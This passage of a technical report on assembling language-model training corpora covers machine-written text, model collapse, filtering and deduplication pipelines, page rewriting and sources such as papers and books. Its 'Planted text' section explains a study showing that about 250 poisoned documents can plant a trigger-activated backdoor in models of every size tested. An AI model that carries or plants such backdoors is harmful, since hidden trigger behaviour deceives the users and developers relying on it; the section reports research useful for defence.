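*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares subreddits where people ask for information with control subreddits. After ChatGPT's release, machine-written comments in the information-seeking subreddits fell by 5.7 per cent relative to the controls. Because this result is relative, machine text could have grown in both groups.

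None of this evidence gives the share of Reddit text that was machine-written in 2025 or 2026. Long Reddit comments seem to have been mostly human-written through the end of 2024, which gives builders who care chiefly about human authorship a reason to keep those comments. That reason may not apply to builders who care about tone or accuracy.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when each new model trains on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to it with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), successive models gradually lose information about the original data until their output is uniform and often meaningless.

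Rare cases disappear first, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 human documents contain many facts that each appear in only one document. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes 10,000 new documents in which everything has its original probability. The chance that a given fact appears in none of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

The next model trains only on the new documents. If a fact is missing from them, that model cannot learn it or pass it on. The surviving facts now appear once, twice or several times, by luck, and each runs the same risk in the next round. If q_n is the share of these facts lost after n rounds, then approximately

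q_(n+1) = e^(q_n − 1), with q_0 = 0.

About 53 per cent of the rare facts are gone after two rounds, 73 per cent after five and 84 per cent after ten. A fact that started in 100 documents would almost certainly still be there. The average output can therefore look fine for a long time while unusual knowledge is lost.

Real models also add errors of their own, which later models then learn as if they were data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses this for a Gaussian, the familiar bell-shaped distribution, when synthetic samples completely replace real ones. It measures the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. After T generations the expected distance from the original is at least

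1 − exp(−T² d / (128πn)),

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n the smallest sample size. If d and n are equal, this minimum is about 0.2 per cent after one generation, 22 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after twenty. The damage grows with the square of T because each generation estimates the spread of the data from samples whose spread was already wrong.

Both calculations assume that machine text replaces human text. If the builder in the example had kept the 10,000 original documents in every training set, no fact could have vanished, although each would have made up a smaller share of the data as it grew. This is the main reply to the collapse argument, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews several results that support it. In linear regression, a simple setting that allows exact proofs, test error does not grow without limit when each generation keeps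 the real data and adds synthetic data to it. In a variant where each model trains on a sample of the accumulated data, the error levels off. *The Deterministic Horizon* also finds that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome.

Corpus builders are much closer to this second situation. Old Common Crawl snapshots are still available, and people wrote most of the pages even in the newest one. The simple theory also leaves out the fact that people choose which model outputs to publish and often edit them.

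Other theorists think the reply goes too far. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites an argument that accumulation only delays the decline. If so, each generation may need fresh human text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when training uses synthetic data alone, and cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data.

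Much of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary. Under one, a model gets worse with each training cycle until it is useless. The paper uses a weaker definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Suppose that doubling a human corpus with more human text would cut a model's error from 20 to 10 per cent, but doubling it with machine text cuts the error only to 18 per cent. The model has collapsed only under the second definition.

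Models therefore look unlikely to decline steadily into uselessness if their builder keeps the human text. It is still quite possible that a machine-written page is worth much less than a human one, and that adding more such pages eventually gains nothing. The theory does not establish how much less a machine-written page is worth, because its proofs cover settings far simpler than a web corpus.

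### Date cut-offs

The surest way to avoid machine text is to use only pages that existed before late 2022. The date of a crawl snapshot is enough to establish this, since every page in it must have existed when it was crawled. Publication dates are much less reliable, because most pages lack them and a site can rewrite an article without changing the date. Dolma's Reddit archive ends in March 2023, so all but its last four months would meet the cutoff.

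A strict cut-off leaves the model without information about anything later, including new laws, software and scientific results. It also discards good human text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the August 2026 snapshot has about three human pages for every one with machine text, though many of the human pages also appear in older snapshots. A builder could take most of the corpus from early snapshots and add recent text from a smaller set of sources, but would have to check those sources some other way.

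### Detectors and the base rate

A detector lets a builder keep recent text, but as with the classifier for forum threads, the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how much machine text is in the pool. Let p be the machine-written share, s the share of machine text that the detector catches and f the share of human text that it wrongly flags. The human share of the flagged pages is then

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp).

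The table applies this to a million pages, with f at 1 per cent and s at 72 per cent, the figure for Open Pangram on English test documents.

| | Pool 10% machine-written | Pool 50% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages flagged | 72,000 | 360,000 |
| Human pages flagged | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Human share of flagged pages | 11% | 1.4% |
| Pages left after removing the flagged ones | 919,000 | 635,000 |
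| Machine-written share of the pages left | 3.0% | 22% |

One flag in nine is wrong in the cleaner pool, while nearly every flag is right in the dirtier pool. But even after the flagged text is removed, more than a fifth of the dirtier pool is machine-written. As machine text spreads, builders have less reason to worry about false flags and more to worry about text the detector misses.

The 1 per cent rate is also optimistic. Visokay and colleagues measured 4.5 per cent on real English-only pages. At that rate, 36 per cent of flags in the cleaner pool would be wrong, and about 6 per cent in the dirtier one. The machine-written share of the remaining text would hardly change.

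Detector errors are not random, so they can harm a corpus more than losing a few per cent of human pages at random, which would matter little. At the 28.5 per cent rate on bilingual pages, a builder using the detector without correction would throw away a large part of the web's bilingual writing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older detector, built to spot GPT-2's output, on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of posts by other users. That gap is small, and some of the posts may have been machine-written, but it suggests the same risk of removing the work of people who write unusually.

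Detection also takes computing time. Open Pangram processed about 30 texts a second in Visokay and colleagues' tests. At that speed, scoring the 1.6 billion pages with enough text in a typical snapshot would take about 20 months, though a builder can split the work among many processors.

### Trusted sources and provenance records

Choosing sources that have a reason to keep machine text out takes less work than scoring every page. University and government sites have far less of it than commercial ones. However, such sources supply little text, and the most central domains account for only 2.7 per cent of usable pages in the August 2026 snapshot. Curators also need to recheck the sources they trust. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found signs of AI use in about 9 per cent of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers. Scientific papers also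 show signs of AI use.

A provenance record would state who wrote a text, when, and with what tools. *Context Collapse* lists filtering by provenance among the remedies for collapse. With reliable records, builders would not have to guess from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. But publishers would have to create the records, and most existing pages have none, so builders who accepted only pages with records would lose most of the web. If they also accepted pages without records, people could hide machine text by leaving the record out.

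It is hard to establish after the fact whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In October 2026, for example, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

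### Planted text

Planted text is meant to change what a model does, unlike most machine-written pages, which are meant to attract readers or customers. It can work in quantities far too small to show up in the percentages above.

Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, tested how many planted documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing a fixed number of planted documents into the training data. The intended behaviour was producing gibberish.

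The team found that about 250 documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text used to train the smaller models made little difference.

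A builder therefore cannot rely on bad text being a tiny share of the corpus, or on diluting it with more good text, because the number of planted documents that get through matters more for this kind of attack than their proportion. Random sampling is also unlikely to find them. Dolma has about 4.4 billion documents, so an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1 in 1,750 chance of seeing any of 250 planted ones. Even trusted sources are vulnerable, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia.

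The experiments have several large limitations. They used at most 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, while recent corpora contain many trillions of tokens. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the study does not show how many would have survived a real developer's filters and deduplication. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

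Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex ones, such as bypassing a model's safety training, which earlier work found harder to achieve. The team did test that behaviour in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, and again the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Anthropic thinks the problem somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the corpus and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method.

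The result probably does not carry over to ordinary falsehoods. An attacker can choose a trigger that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no amount of clean text contradicts the planted examples of it. But many accurate pages would contradict a false claim about a common medicine, so the proportion of false to accurate text should still matter there.

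## Filtering web text: rules, classifiers and their errors

Most of the pages that corpus builders discard are in the wrong language, repeat other pages or contain little besides menus, rather than being planted or machine-written. Builders remove them with a series of filters, usually starting with those that need the least compute so that the more demanding ones have less to process.

This section uses an invented web page to show what each filter does. A retired fitter explains in 400 words, on a small site about home heating, why a boiler keeps losing pressure. The page also has a menu, a cookie notice, two readers' comments and a description of one make of valve as "bloody useless".

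### From web address to plain text

The first filter checks only the page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on the words in each address, with worse words counting more. This stage removes very little. In *FLUX* (2026), a domain blocklist applied to part of a 2025 crawl removed 0.26 per cent of the tokens, and three lists of bad words removed less than 0.1 per cent more. Word lists can also reject harmless sites. A list that matched "sex" anywhere in an address would reject a site with "Essex" in its address. The mildest list in *FLUX* therefore requires two matches.

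Next, a program extracts the text from the page's HTML. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these keep most of the menus and notices. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared these files with the output of two extraction programs, resiliparse and trafilatura. DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a testbed for comparing training sets. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed recipes for training models on the data each team selects. Its "Core" score averages results on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

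The ready-made files averaged 2,824 tokens a page, compared with 1,329 for resiliparse and 1,179 for trafilatura. Models trained on the ready-made files scored 20.7 on Core, compared with 24.1 for resiliparse and 24.5 for trafilatura. The team chose resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as trafilatura and scored nearly as well. Removing menus therefore raised scores more than many of the more sophisticated filters that follow.

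### Language and surface rules

Many corpus builders identify the language of a page with fastText, a program for classifying text. *CCNet* (2019) uses a fastText model that takes short sequences of characters as features, gives each of 176 languages a score from 0 to 1, and processes about 1,000 documents a second on one processor core. The pipeline discards a page if no language scores above 0.5.

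An English filter removes more text than any other single rule, but the reported share depends on the unit. The filter removed about half of documents for RefinedWeb. Soldaini and colleagues report that it removed 62 per cent of web pages by size for Dolma, and Mohri and colleagues found that it removed 72 per cent of tokens from a sample of the DCLM pool. Tokenizers built mainly from English text split other languages into more tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

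Simple rules then reject pages that don't look like ordinary prose. A repetition rule rejects a page if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short word sequences are duplicates. A stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of words from the list "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Other rules limit page length, average word length, or the share of lines that are bullet points.

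The fitter's page passes all of these, but a rule against profanity might reject it for "bloody". *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, avoids this problem by limiting the proportion of profane words, so that an isolated one does not get the whole page rejected.

### Removing copies

Deduplication comes next in this pipeline, although some builders remove exact copies at the start. *Olmo 3* describes three steps:

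| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Pool after the rules | 38.7 |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 |
| Cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the pool | 9.7 |

The last step removed few documents but 14 per cent of the remaining text.

To find near-copies, a builder can treat each document as the set of short word sequences it contains. The Jaccard similarity of documents A and B is the number of sequences they share divided by the number in either:

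J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two versions of the boiler page share 380 sequences out of 420, their similarity J is 0.90. MinHash, a common form of near-duplicate search, avoids comparing every pair of documents in full. It converts each document's sequences to numbers and keeps the smallest. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals J, so repeating this with different conversions gives a short list of numbers for each document, from which J can be estimated.

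*Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-duplicates, so an article first published in 2019 can appear in the corpus with a 2024 crawl date. Builders who want to exclude text from after ChatGPT's release should apply the date cut-off before deduplicating this way.

MinHash misses pages that repeat each other's content in different words or numbers. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan, reports groups of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that followed a single template, such as salary calculators for different American states. The team looked for such pages by comparing embeddings of whole documents. This method can wrongly match two pages on a narrow technical subject, because they naturally use the same terms. In the highest band of similarity, 37.5 per cent of the matches were false. Requiring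 evidence from several matches before deleting a page reduced that to 28 per cent.

### How much text is left

Mohri and colleagues measured what several filters leave of a random sample of the DCLM pool, which they needed for the training experiments covered in a later section:

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
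| RefinedWeb-style set: these three and similar rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline: the above, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

If the first three filters were independent, together they would leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or 6.4 per cent. The RefinedWeb-style set leaves twice that, even though it has more rules, so the filters must largely reject the same pages. Many of the pages the stop-word rule removes, for example, are probably not in English.

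The last row matters most in the argument over quality, because deduplication and the classifier together remove five sixths of the text that passes the rules, and much of what they remove is readable English.

### DCLM's quality classifier

The DCLM classifier is also a fastText program, but its features are words and pairs of adjacent words. Each feature has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. For a page with n features, the program averages their vectors,

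h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n,

and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1,

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where w and b are also learned in training. If w · h + b is 0, the score is 0.5. A value of 2 gives 0.88 and a value of −2 gives 0.12.

Word order affects the score only through adjacent word pairs, and a factual error barely changes the score. Suppose the fitter's page tells readers to close the filling valve after topping up the boiler, and a copy of the page tells them to leave it open. Only a few of several hundred features would differ, so the two pages would get nearly the same score.

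The classifier's scores depend on its training examples. Li, Fang and colleagues trained it on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and half came from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each subreddit question with its highest-scoring answer and kept the pair only if the question scored at least 0, the answer scored at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments.

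They then kept the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores. With models of about 7 billion parameters, this choice of examples did better than the conventional ones:

| Good examples | Core score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes and r/explainlikeimfive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

Keeping the top 15 per cent instead lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping the top 20 per cent lowered it to 38.7. The team did not have enough computing power to test how much results vary between repeated runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

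Reddit answers therefore helped to define good text for one of the best-known open corpora. *Olmo 3* kept both sets of examples, even though its list of sources has no Reddit archive, and added two collections of chatbot conversations. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the good examples for OpenAI's GPT-3 classifier included pages from WebText, which were chosen through Reddit.

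Filtering by site is thus different from filtering by text quality. A builder can block every page on Reddit and still select pages because they resemble popular Reddit answers. A site's prominence isn't a good guide to the quality of its text. Li, Fang and colleagues divided pages into five groups by PageRank, a measure of how well linked a site is, and trained a model on each group. None of these models did as well as one trained on a sample of all five groups.

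Training on OpenHermes probably also strengthens the tendency of quality classifiers to keep machine-written pages.

### Grading pages for educational value

FineWeb-Edu, another widely used corpus, selects pages for educational value. Its builders used a large language model, Llama 3 70B, to grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5 by adding points for listed criteria. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the grades, because running the large one on every page would take too much compute. Pages that score 3 or higher are usually kept.

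The small model has 110 million parameters and can use word order, which the DCLM classifier mostly ignores. However, it can process at most 512 tokens (about 380 words) at a time. Any errors the large model made also carry over into the small model's grades.

The two systems might score the fitter's page differently. It resembles the DCLM examples because it answers a practical question in plain language, but a grader looking for teaching material could give it a 2.

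Li, Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens each from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The DCLM model had a Core score of 48.9, compared with 41.9 for the FineWeb-Edu model. The team built DCLM, so the comparison isn't independent. The corpora also differ in text extraction and deduplication, so the gap may not come from their classifiers alone.

### What error rates mean in practice

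Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages are good, and that a filter keeps 80 per cent of the good pages and 10 per cent of the bad ones:

| | Good pages | Bad pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Kept | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Removed | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Only 47 per cent of the kept pages are good because good pages were rare to begin with, the same base-rate problem that affects detectors of machine text. That is still nearly five times the original share. A second filter with the same error rates, but mistakes unrelated to the first one's, would leave 64 good pages and 9 bad ones. The kept text would then be 88 per cent good, but more than a third of the original good pages would be gone. Real filters tend to make similar mistakes, so a second one usually helps less than this.

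Accuracy is a poor way to judge such a filter. The one in the table classifies 890 of the 1,000 pages correctly, but a filter that rejected every page would classify 900 correctly. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that two fastText classifiers for Arabic web text had high accuracy on one set of test pages but identified none of the good ones.

### How filters go wrong

Quality classifiers can reward style rather than content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7 per cent of the pages went from failing the filter to passing it. Two similar classifiers showed larger average increases.

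The rewriting model probably changed some of the content despite its instructions, so these figures are approximate. The original grades also seem to be part of the problem. Human graders scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the large language model did. But the researchers had picked pages where rewriting changed the score most, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Classifiers trained on questions and answers have a different bias, against news articles. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) repeated the DCLM set-up, and the classifier gave some well-written, informative news articles a 0 per cent probability of being good. This is probably because news articles are common among the ordinary web pages used as bad examples and rare among the good examples.

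Filtering rules designed for ordinary prose often reject formulas, code and tables. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI describes applying a common set of rules, at their usual thresholds, to the mathematics, science and programming pages it had chosen for the corpus of a large open-weight model. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. These figures measure disagreement with Reflection AI's own selection, but a difference in preferences is unlikely to explain so large a loss.

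Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the usual rules kept 32.6 per cent of their pages, while their relaxed rules kept 87.3 per cent. The gap alone can't prove that the usual rules discard too much useful text, though the researchers regard it as proof. A rule that removed nothing would keep every page. Their better evidence is that the relaxed rules made few mistakes on a sample checked by models and people.

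Gururangan and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3-style quality filtering favoured the prose of wealthier, better-educated writers. This is to be expected when the classifier's examples of good text are encyclopedia articles, published books and pages that Reddit users liked, because it learns the vocabulary of their writers.

Filtering can remove dialect text at two stages. A language identifier trained mostly on standard English may give a dialect page a score below 0.5, which removes the page before its quality is measured. If the page passes, its words and word pairs may be rare among the good examples, which lowers its quality score. Filtering can also remove text on minority topics in this way. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared 26 subject areas and found that a fixed threshold over-represents some of them, with science among the highest scorers. A model trained on the filtered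 text would have less to learn from in the other subjects.

A stricter quality threshold always raises the average score of the kept text, but it doesn't always improve the model. *Olmo 3* tested this with one-billion-parameter models, measuring how many bits they needed to encode each byte of test answers (lower is better). Keeping the best 5 per cent of pages instead of the best 30 per cent worsened the figure for general questions from 1.031 to 1.065, but improved the figure for mathematics from 0.870 to 0.843. Repetition probably caused part of the worse result on general questions, because the model had to go through the smaller set about eleven times.

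The choice of tests can also hide a filter's weaknesses. Many of DCLM's tests are questions with short answers, and its classifier gives higher scores to text in question-and-answer form, so some of the classifier's advantage may come from this shared format. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the advantage, since removing training text that matched two of the tests did not lower the scores. The models were weaker at code and mathematics than at language tasks, which Li, Fang and colleagues attribute to DCLM's focus on language understanding.

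Builders can find many of these errors by reading a random sample of rejected pages, or by running the filter on text they already know to be good and comparing how much it removes from each subject, dialect and format. They can also test models trained on the filtered text on tasks that were not used to choose the filter.

### Remedies

One remedy is to sort pages by subject before filtering them. Reflection AI separated mathematics, code and other science from general English and developed rules for each. Its staff used a program to propose rules, then read the pages each rule would remove before accepting it. The resulting rules and classifiers removed 86 per cent of the deduplicated general English text, but only 45 per cent of the mathematics. Li, Zhou and colleagues sent pages on mathematics, science and code straight to a model-based filter, skipping the rules.

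Other filters combine several scores. *GneissWeb* (2025) pairs the DCLM classifier with a second one, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had graded as educational. The CuraWeb team scored every page on nine qualities, including coherence, knowledge, reasoning and safety, and kept only pages that met a minimum score on each of four basic qualities. For sampling, the team combined the writing scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises a single bad score heavily. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1.

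Correlations among the nine scores reach 0.69 in Li, Zhou and colleagues' own figures, although they describe the scores as largely independent. All nine come from a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o, so a bias in GPT-4o could affect them all. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that their corpus improved a 3-billion-parameter model by an average of 1.8 per cent over rival corpora. This is Meituan's own result for the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the extra scores contributed.

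*TBDFiltering*, by researchers at Google, filters web pages without a trained classifier. The method groups similar pages into a tree, in which large clusters divide into smaller ones. A language model grades a random sample of pages from a cluster. If nearly all of them are good, the method keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all are bad, it discards it. If the sample is mixed, the method repeats the process on the smaller clusters inside that one.

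The researchers prove a limit on the error. With N graded pages per cluster, K final clusters and a permitted failure probability of δ, the average quality of the kept text is at least

1 − β − √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N),

where β is the share of bad pages that the method tolerates in a sample. For 1,000 clusters and δ of 5 per cent, the last term is 0.32 with 100 graded pages per cluster and 0.10 with 1,000. The second case needs at most 2 million gradings, which is few for a corpus of billions of pages.

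The weakness of this method is that it keeps or discards each page along with its cluster. It will discard a good page grouped with hundreds of bad ones on the same subject, possibly without the language model having read it. *TBDFiltering* reports better results than the FineWeb-Edu method but calls the comparison inconclusive, because the two used different language models as graders.

Builders can also train a better classifier. Reflection AI compared its own classifier with those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu on a small set of difficult pages that its staff had labelled by hand. It measured the probability that each classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Reflection AI's 0.91. The company had selected pages to expose particular failures, so the first two scores are weak evidence of how those classifiers perform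 on typical pages.

The company trained models on text ranked by its own classifier and by DCLM's. By its calculation, its ranking gave a 1.35-fold gain in computing efficiency on general web text. No outside group has confirmed this, and the company has an interest in the result.

For GPT-3, OpenAI replaced the sharp threshold with random sampling, in which a page's chance of being kept rose with its classifier score. A page with score s was kept with probability (2 − s)^−9, which is 42 per cent for a score of 0.9, 2.6 per cent for 0.5 and 0.2 per cent for 0. A few unusual pages therefore got through despite low scores.

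*Olmo 3* divided each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels, dropped the lowest 40 per cent of each topic, and repeated the better levels more often, up to seven times. In the small-model test described above, this reduced the figure for general questions to 1.000 and did better on mathematics and code than any fixed threshold tested. Ranking pages within topics protects subjects that the classifier generally scores low, but not dialects or styles within a topic.

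The best threshold also seems to depend on the size of the training run. When Reflection AI divided its English web text into 20 levels, its smallest test models did best on the top three and its largest on the top six. It chose the top nine for the final model, which was much larger than any of the test models.

### Rewriting pages instead of deleting them

A filter can reject a page with useful information because of how the page presents it. Instead of deleting the page, a corpus builder can have a language model rewrite it to remove clutter and put the explanation in order. For example, a fitter's page about a valve might become a numbered list of checks, without the cookie notice or the fitter's opinion of the valve.

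The *Olmo 3* team measured the effect on mathematics. They took FineMath4+, a collection of 9.6 billion tokens of highly rated web pages, and had the model Qwen3 32B rewrite it into 5.6 billion tokens. They then continued training a base model on an even mixture of ordinary text and the data under test, and divided the change in test scores by the billions of tokens used:

| Data | Gain in mathematics per billion tokens |
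|---|---|
| FineMath4+, original pages | 1.5 |
| CraneMath, the rewritten pages | 4.9 |
| MegaMath-Web, original pages | 1.3 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, an earlier rewrite of MegaMath pages | 1.7 |
| MegaMatt, the team's rewrite of its more recent pages | 3.4 |

Comparing gains per token favours small data sets, because the first tokens of any new material help most. In the first pair, rewriting still gave the larger total gain, about 21 points for CraneMath against 10 for the original pages, although the model saw fewer tokens of CraneMath. The second pair of rewrites shows that the gain depends heavily on the recipe and the choice of pages.

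The team also rewrote Python programs, first to improve their style and then to make them more efficient. Training on 19 billion tokens of a mixture that included the rewritten code raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 21.5 to 35.1. The score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 56.6 to 54.3. The team did not do a matching run with the original programs, so some of the programming gain may come from seeing more code.

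These results support rewriting good pages on mathematics, and perhaps code. They are much weaker evidence for rewriting poor pages on general subjects, because FineMath4+ had already passed a strict quality filter. Qwen3 is also good at mathematics, so it may have corrected mistakes or filled in missing steps. In that case, some of the gain came from the rewriting model's knowledge rather than from the page.

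Rewriting can make false text harder to remove. If the careless copy of the boiler page is rewritten, its advice to leave the valve open may come out in tidy, confident prose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that such polishing raises quality scores, so a builder who rewrites first and filters afterwards will let in pages that the filter would have stopped. Filtering first is safer but discards many of the badly written pages that rewriting was supposed to save. The rewriting model can also add its own mistakes, and checking its output against billions of originals would be expensive.

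Rewritten pages are also synthetic text. A corpus that relies on one rewriting model will have less variety of style than the web, and worries about model collapse apply if builders discard the originals. If they keep each original and record which model rewrote it, a later builder can undo the change.

Licences can be an obstacle too. The *Olmo 3* team made CraneMath to avoid the licence on a similar existing set. That set came from a Llama model, and Llama's licence would have required any model trained on the text to have "Llama" in its name.

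## Collecting scientific papers and books

Corpus builders who don't trust web filters can collect papers and books, the main sources of text that editors, reviewers or librarians have already partly selected. There is far less of this text than web text, much of it exists only as page images, and most of it is under copyright.

### How much text there is

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind the OLMo models, has released one of the largest open sets of academic text. Its *Dolma 3 Pool* contains 972 billion tokens from 101 million academic PDFs, and another 21.4 billion from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. The PDFs are 1 per cent of the pool's documents but 10 per cent of its tokens, because they average about 9,600 tokens each, compared with about 840 for a web page.

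Hugging Face has built a larger collection from PDFs of every kind. According to *FinePDFs* (2025), it holds more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. Much of that is reports, manuals and government documents, so its size overstates the supply of research papers.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, scanned in a project with Google that began in 2006. Two other collections, Common Corpus and the Common Pile, accept any kind of text with a suitable licence.

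| Collection | Size | Contents | Age of text | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 science PDFs | 972 billion tokens | Academic documents | Mostly recent decades | Open licence on the collection; papers keep their own copyright |
| FinePDFs | Over 3 trillion tokens | PDFs of all kinds | Mostly recent decades | Documents keep their own copyright |
| Institutional Books | 242 billion tokens | Library books | 60% from 1820 to 1920 | Public domain, released on non-commercial terms |
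| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Books, newspapers, papers, code, official documents | Mixed, with much old text | Public domain or permissive licence |
| Common Pile | About 8 terabytes | 30 sources, including papers, books and code | Mixed | Public domain or open licence |

These sizes are only roughly comparable because token counts depend on the tokenizer. Cargnelutti and colleagues counted their whole collection with the tokenizers of five models and got totals from 248 to 312 billion tokens.

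A collection's licence is separate from the copyright in its texts. Ai2's licence covers the database and leaves each paper's copyright with its owner. Harvard's books are free of copyright, but their first release came with non-commercial terms, so a company could not simply download it and train a product on it. Cargnelutti and colleagues checked each volume's copyright status by matching its barcode to the rights records of HathiTrust, a digital library. They left out 16,902 volumes known to be in copyright and about 75,000 of unknown status, and they warn that some of the rest may still be protected outside the United States.

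Copyright is also why the free books are so old. American copyright can last 95 years from publication, so in 2026 only books published in 1930 or earlier are sure to be out of copyright.

Ai2's academic text and Harvard's books together come to about 1.2 trillion tokens. The corpora described earlier in this report run to as much as 20.7 trillion, so a builder could fill one that large with these papers and books only by repeating them many times. Copyrighted books contain much more text. *AI firms' mass purchase and destruction of books for model training* (Pala, 2026) reports that Google has scanned over 40 million books. If they average about 246,000 tokens each, as Harvard's do, they hold nearly 10 trillion tokens, including text duplicated between editions. Outside developers can't download that collection.

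### Fetching the files

PDFs make up only about 0.6 per cent of Common Crawl's files, and many of the archive's copies are incomplete. Until April 2025, Common Crawl truncated files larger than 1 megabyte; it then raised the limit to 5 megabytes. Few web pages exceed 1 megabyte, but PDFs often do because they contain images and fonts. In one 2023 crawl, the limit and other interruptions truncated 25.6 per cent of PDFs and about 2 per cent of web pages.

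Hugging Face therefore tried to download 303 million files again from their original addresses. It retrieved 162 million, of which 137 million were PDFs. The success rate fell steeply for older crawls because many links were dead. After adding the complete files from Common Crawl and removing exact copies and corrupted files, the team had 1.29 billion PDFs. Long documents, which include most books and theses, are the most likely to exceed the size limit, so a builder who skips the second download loses the kind of text a PDF collection is supposed to supply.

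Printed books need scanning before they can be added to a corpus. A library that wants to keep its books has to leave them bound and turn the pages during scanning. A commercial scanning company can cut off the spine and feed the loose pages through a machine, which is faster and cheaper but destroys the book.

### Turning pages into text

HTML marks which text on a web page is a heading and which is a paragraph. A PDF instead contains drawing instructions, such as placing a certain letter at a certain point, and these may not be stored in reading order. A program that extracts text in the stored order may read straight across two columns or put a caption in the middle of a sentence. Scanned pages are even harder to extract text from because they contain only images.

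Three kinds of program deal with this. A parser reads the stored text and guesses the structure from positions and font sizes. A layout program uses a small model to find blocks such as columns and tables, then puts the stored text into them. Optical character recognition (OCR) works from the image, and the newest systems do it with a vision-language model, which looks at the page and writes out what it contains. Hugging Face published speeds for all three:

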